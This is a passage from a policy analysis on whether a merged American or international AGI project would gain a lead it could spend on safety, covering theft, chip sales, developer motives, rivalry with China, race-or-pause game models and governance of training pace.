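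Theft would be worse, because if a Chinese developer stole the project's newest model and had enough chips to run it, slack would fall almost to zero, less than the leader had before the merger. A merger would also put all the American developers' secrets in one place. MacAskill calls for very strong security against theft by other states. He would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, but that is meant to stop the United States from taking sole control of it. An international project would, however, give more people access, which Forethought admits could make security harder.

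A monopoly could protect its lead by keeping its best models private, which is difficult for a company in a price war. The lead might then grow each year, because followers could neither copy those models nor use them for research. Qi cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because Anthropic uses AI in its own research. Qi stresses that the evidence doesn't yet show followers falling further behind.

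Chip sales to China could reduce slack more than distillation. Astral Codex Ten estimates that open sales would cut the American computing advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, a twofold advantage gives a lead of only about four to seven months. Astral Codex Ten also expects safety rules to add 1–2% to the cost of training, which by the same calculation would shorten the lead by about two to six days. A government that merged its developers and then allowed open chip sales could lose all the slack it had gained from the merger.

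### What happens to each motive?

Slack measures how much a project could slow down. Whether it would want to depends on which motives survive.

| Motive | Merger of US developers | Project of allied democracies | Project with the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Removes the rush to beat other American models; leaves product competition, investors' claims and Chinese rivals | Much the same, though governments share the cost | Also removes Chinese rivals; leaves product competition and investors' claims |
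| Geopolitical | Leaves rivalry with China and may worsen it; increases allies' fear of dependence | Reduces allies' fear of dependence; may worsen rivalry with China | Removes much of it if each side can check the other; leaves the fear of cheating |
| Prestige | Weakens rivalry between companies; leaves rivalry between teams and adds national pride | Adds disputes over sites and leadership | Weakens the contest to be the first country; leaves disputes over credit |
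| Mission | Removes the wish to get there before a less careful American company; leaves the wish for early benefits | Much the same, with more disagreement about values | Also removes the fear of a less careful Chinese project; leaves the wish for early benefits |

The geopolitical entries assume that geopolitical motives matter to the developers now. If fear of China is also enough on its own to sustain American companies' current pace, but competition for customers masks its effect, merging the companies could leave that pace unchanged.

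Members would still compete on products even if they all used the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic could sell rival coding tools and chatbots, much as telephone companies sold calls over the same satellites. This is less dangerous than competing to build the next model, because a coding tool can improve without a more powerful model. But members would soon ask the project for new features and earlier access. They might also train the shared model further for their own products, so the project would need a rule about how much extra training counts as frontier development.

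Investors would still expect to be paid under a joint project. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public and OpenAI $852 billion in March, so buying both at those prices would cost about $2.35 trillion. That is more than three times the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together forecast for 2026. MacAskill proposes instead that the project hire the AI companies as contractors and let companies buy shares in it. The contractors' shareholders would still expect growth, and Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers. A monopoly could earn more from each model by charging higher prices, which would ease the pressure to release the next one. But member governments would probably object to higher prices, since many would have joined to get cheap access.

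Developers who don't want to join are a harder problem. The closer the others are to merging, the more an outsider stands to gain by carrying on alone. Researchers who dislike the project could leave and start a company, as they often do now. A voluntary merger would therefore need a law against frontier training elsewhere, and MacAskill's proposal includes such a ban for all members. The ban would not stop China, Russia or anyone who improved a published model in secret.

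Competition for prestige would continue under any of the designs. Two large teams at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, compete on the same collider. Both announced evidence for the Higgs boson on the same day in 2012, and physicists trusted the discovery more because two teams had made it. A joint AI project could use rivalry in the same way, by rewarding teams for finding faults in each other's models. Countries also compete for prestige. Europe and Japan argued for about 18 months over which would host ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. A similar dispute would at least delay a joint AI project.

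### Would the project make rivalry with China worse?

A national or allied project might look to Beijing like an attempt to win for good. China's government does not seem to be treating AGI as a race, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. It could respond by merging its own developers, which would replace a commercial contest with one between two states. MacAskill's plan gives Beijing some cause for alarm, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, and countries that kept training their own frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members.

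Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a related problem as a game between two states, each of which either races or pauses. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence, and how sure the states are that anyone can build it. If the two are nearly level and fear losing the race more than catastrophe, both race. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this second outcome "Subversion". A merger of American companies could lead to Subversion, with less racing in the United States and more in China.

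In response, MacAskill proposes making it less damaging to lose the race. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a promise that the project would not violate their sovereignty, and a share of the profits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner does make a joint pause easier to sustain.

However, the offer to China is small. MacAskill reserves 10% of the project for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.9%, compared with 52% for the United States. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. China could buy a larger share by joining, but it would still depend on an American majority to keep the promise about sovereignty.

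Defenders can also argue that, after years of chip controls, a joint project would add less to China's fears than it seems. A single American project would be easier for China to inspect than five companies, and one that visibly slowed down might be less frightening than the present race. Astral Codex Ten suggests that American caution would strengthen officials in Beijing who want more safety. These replies are plausible if the project makes its slowdown easy to verify, but weak if it begins by announcing the largest training run in history.

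### Would a government spend the slack on safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that Washington would be unlikely to do so. The Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. It has also rejected a pause because of China, and merging American companies would not remove that objection. It might use a seven-month lead to get 14 months ahead instead of using the time to work on safety.

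A larger lead does make pausing easier to justify. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe and one that pauses runs none. In a simplified calculation based on their setup, with invented odds, suppose that the other state races, that the risk depends only on whether the winner raced or paused, and that a safe win is worth 1 and losing without a catastrophe is worth 0. If the two states are nearly level, and pausing would cut one state's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, that state should pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 7.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is well ahead, and pausing would cut its chance from 95% to 70%, a catastrophe only has to be about as bad as a safe win is good.

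So slack could persuade a government to pause if it is already somewhat worried about losing control of AI, but it would have little effect on one that thinks the danger is imaginary. It also helps only while the lead lasts. Without an agreement with China, a government that expected safety work to take ten years would see little point in pausing for seven months.

The project's rules could make the United States slow down, but MacAskill's draft does not clearly do so. Its list of major decisions covers the model's goals, the release of its parameters and its deployment, but not the pace of training, so the United States could apparently set that pace alone. The other founders' main protection would be the kill switches, which are a drastic response to a training run whose only problem is its speed. MacAskill accepts that his project would bring AGI sooner, and thinks the ability to stop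 and start justifies this. But that ability is worth much less if the country with the most votes doesn't want to stop. A treaty could address this by requiring six of the nine founders to approve each large training run, though the United States would then be less likely to sign it.
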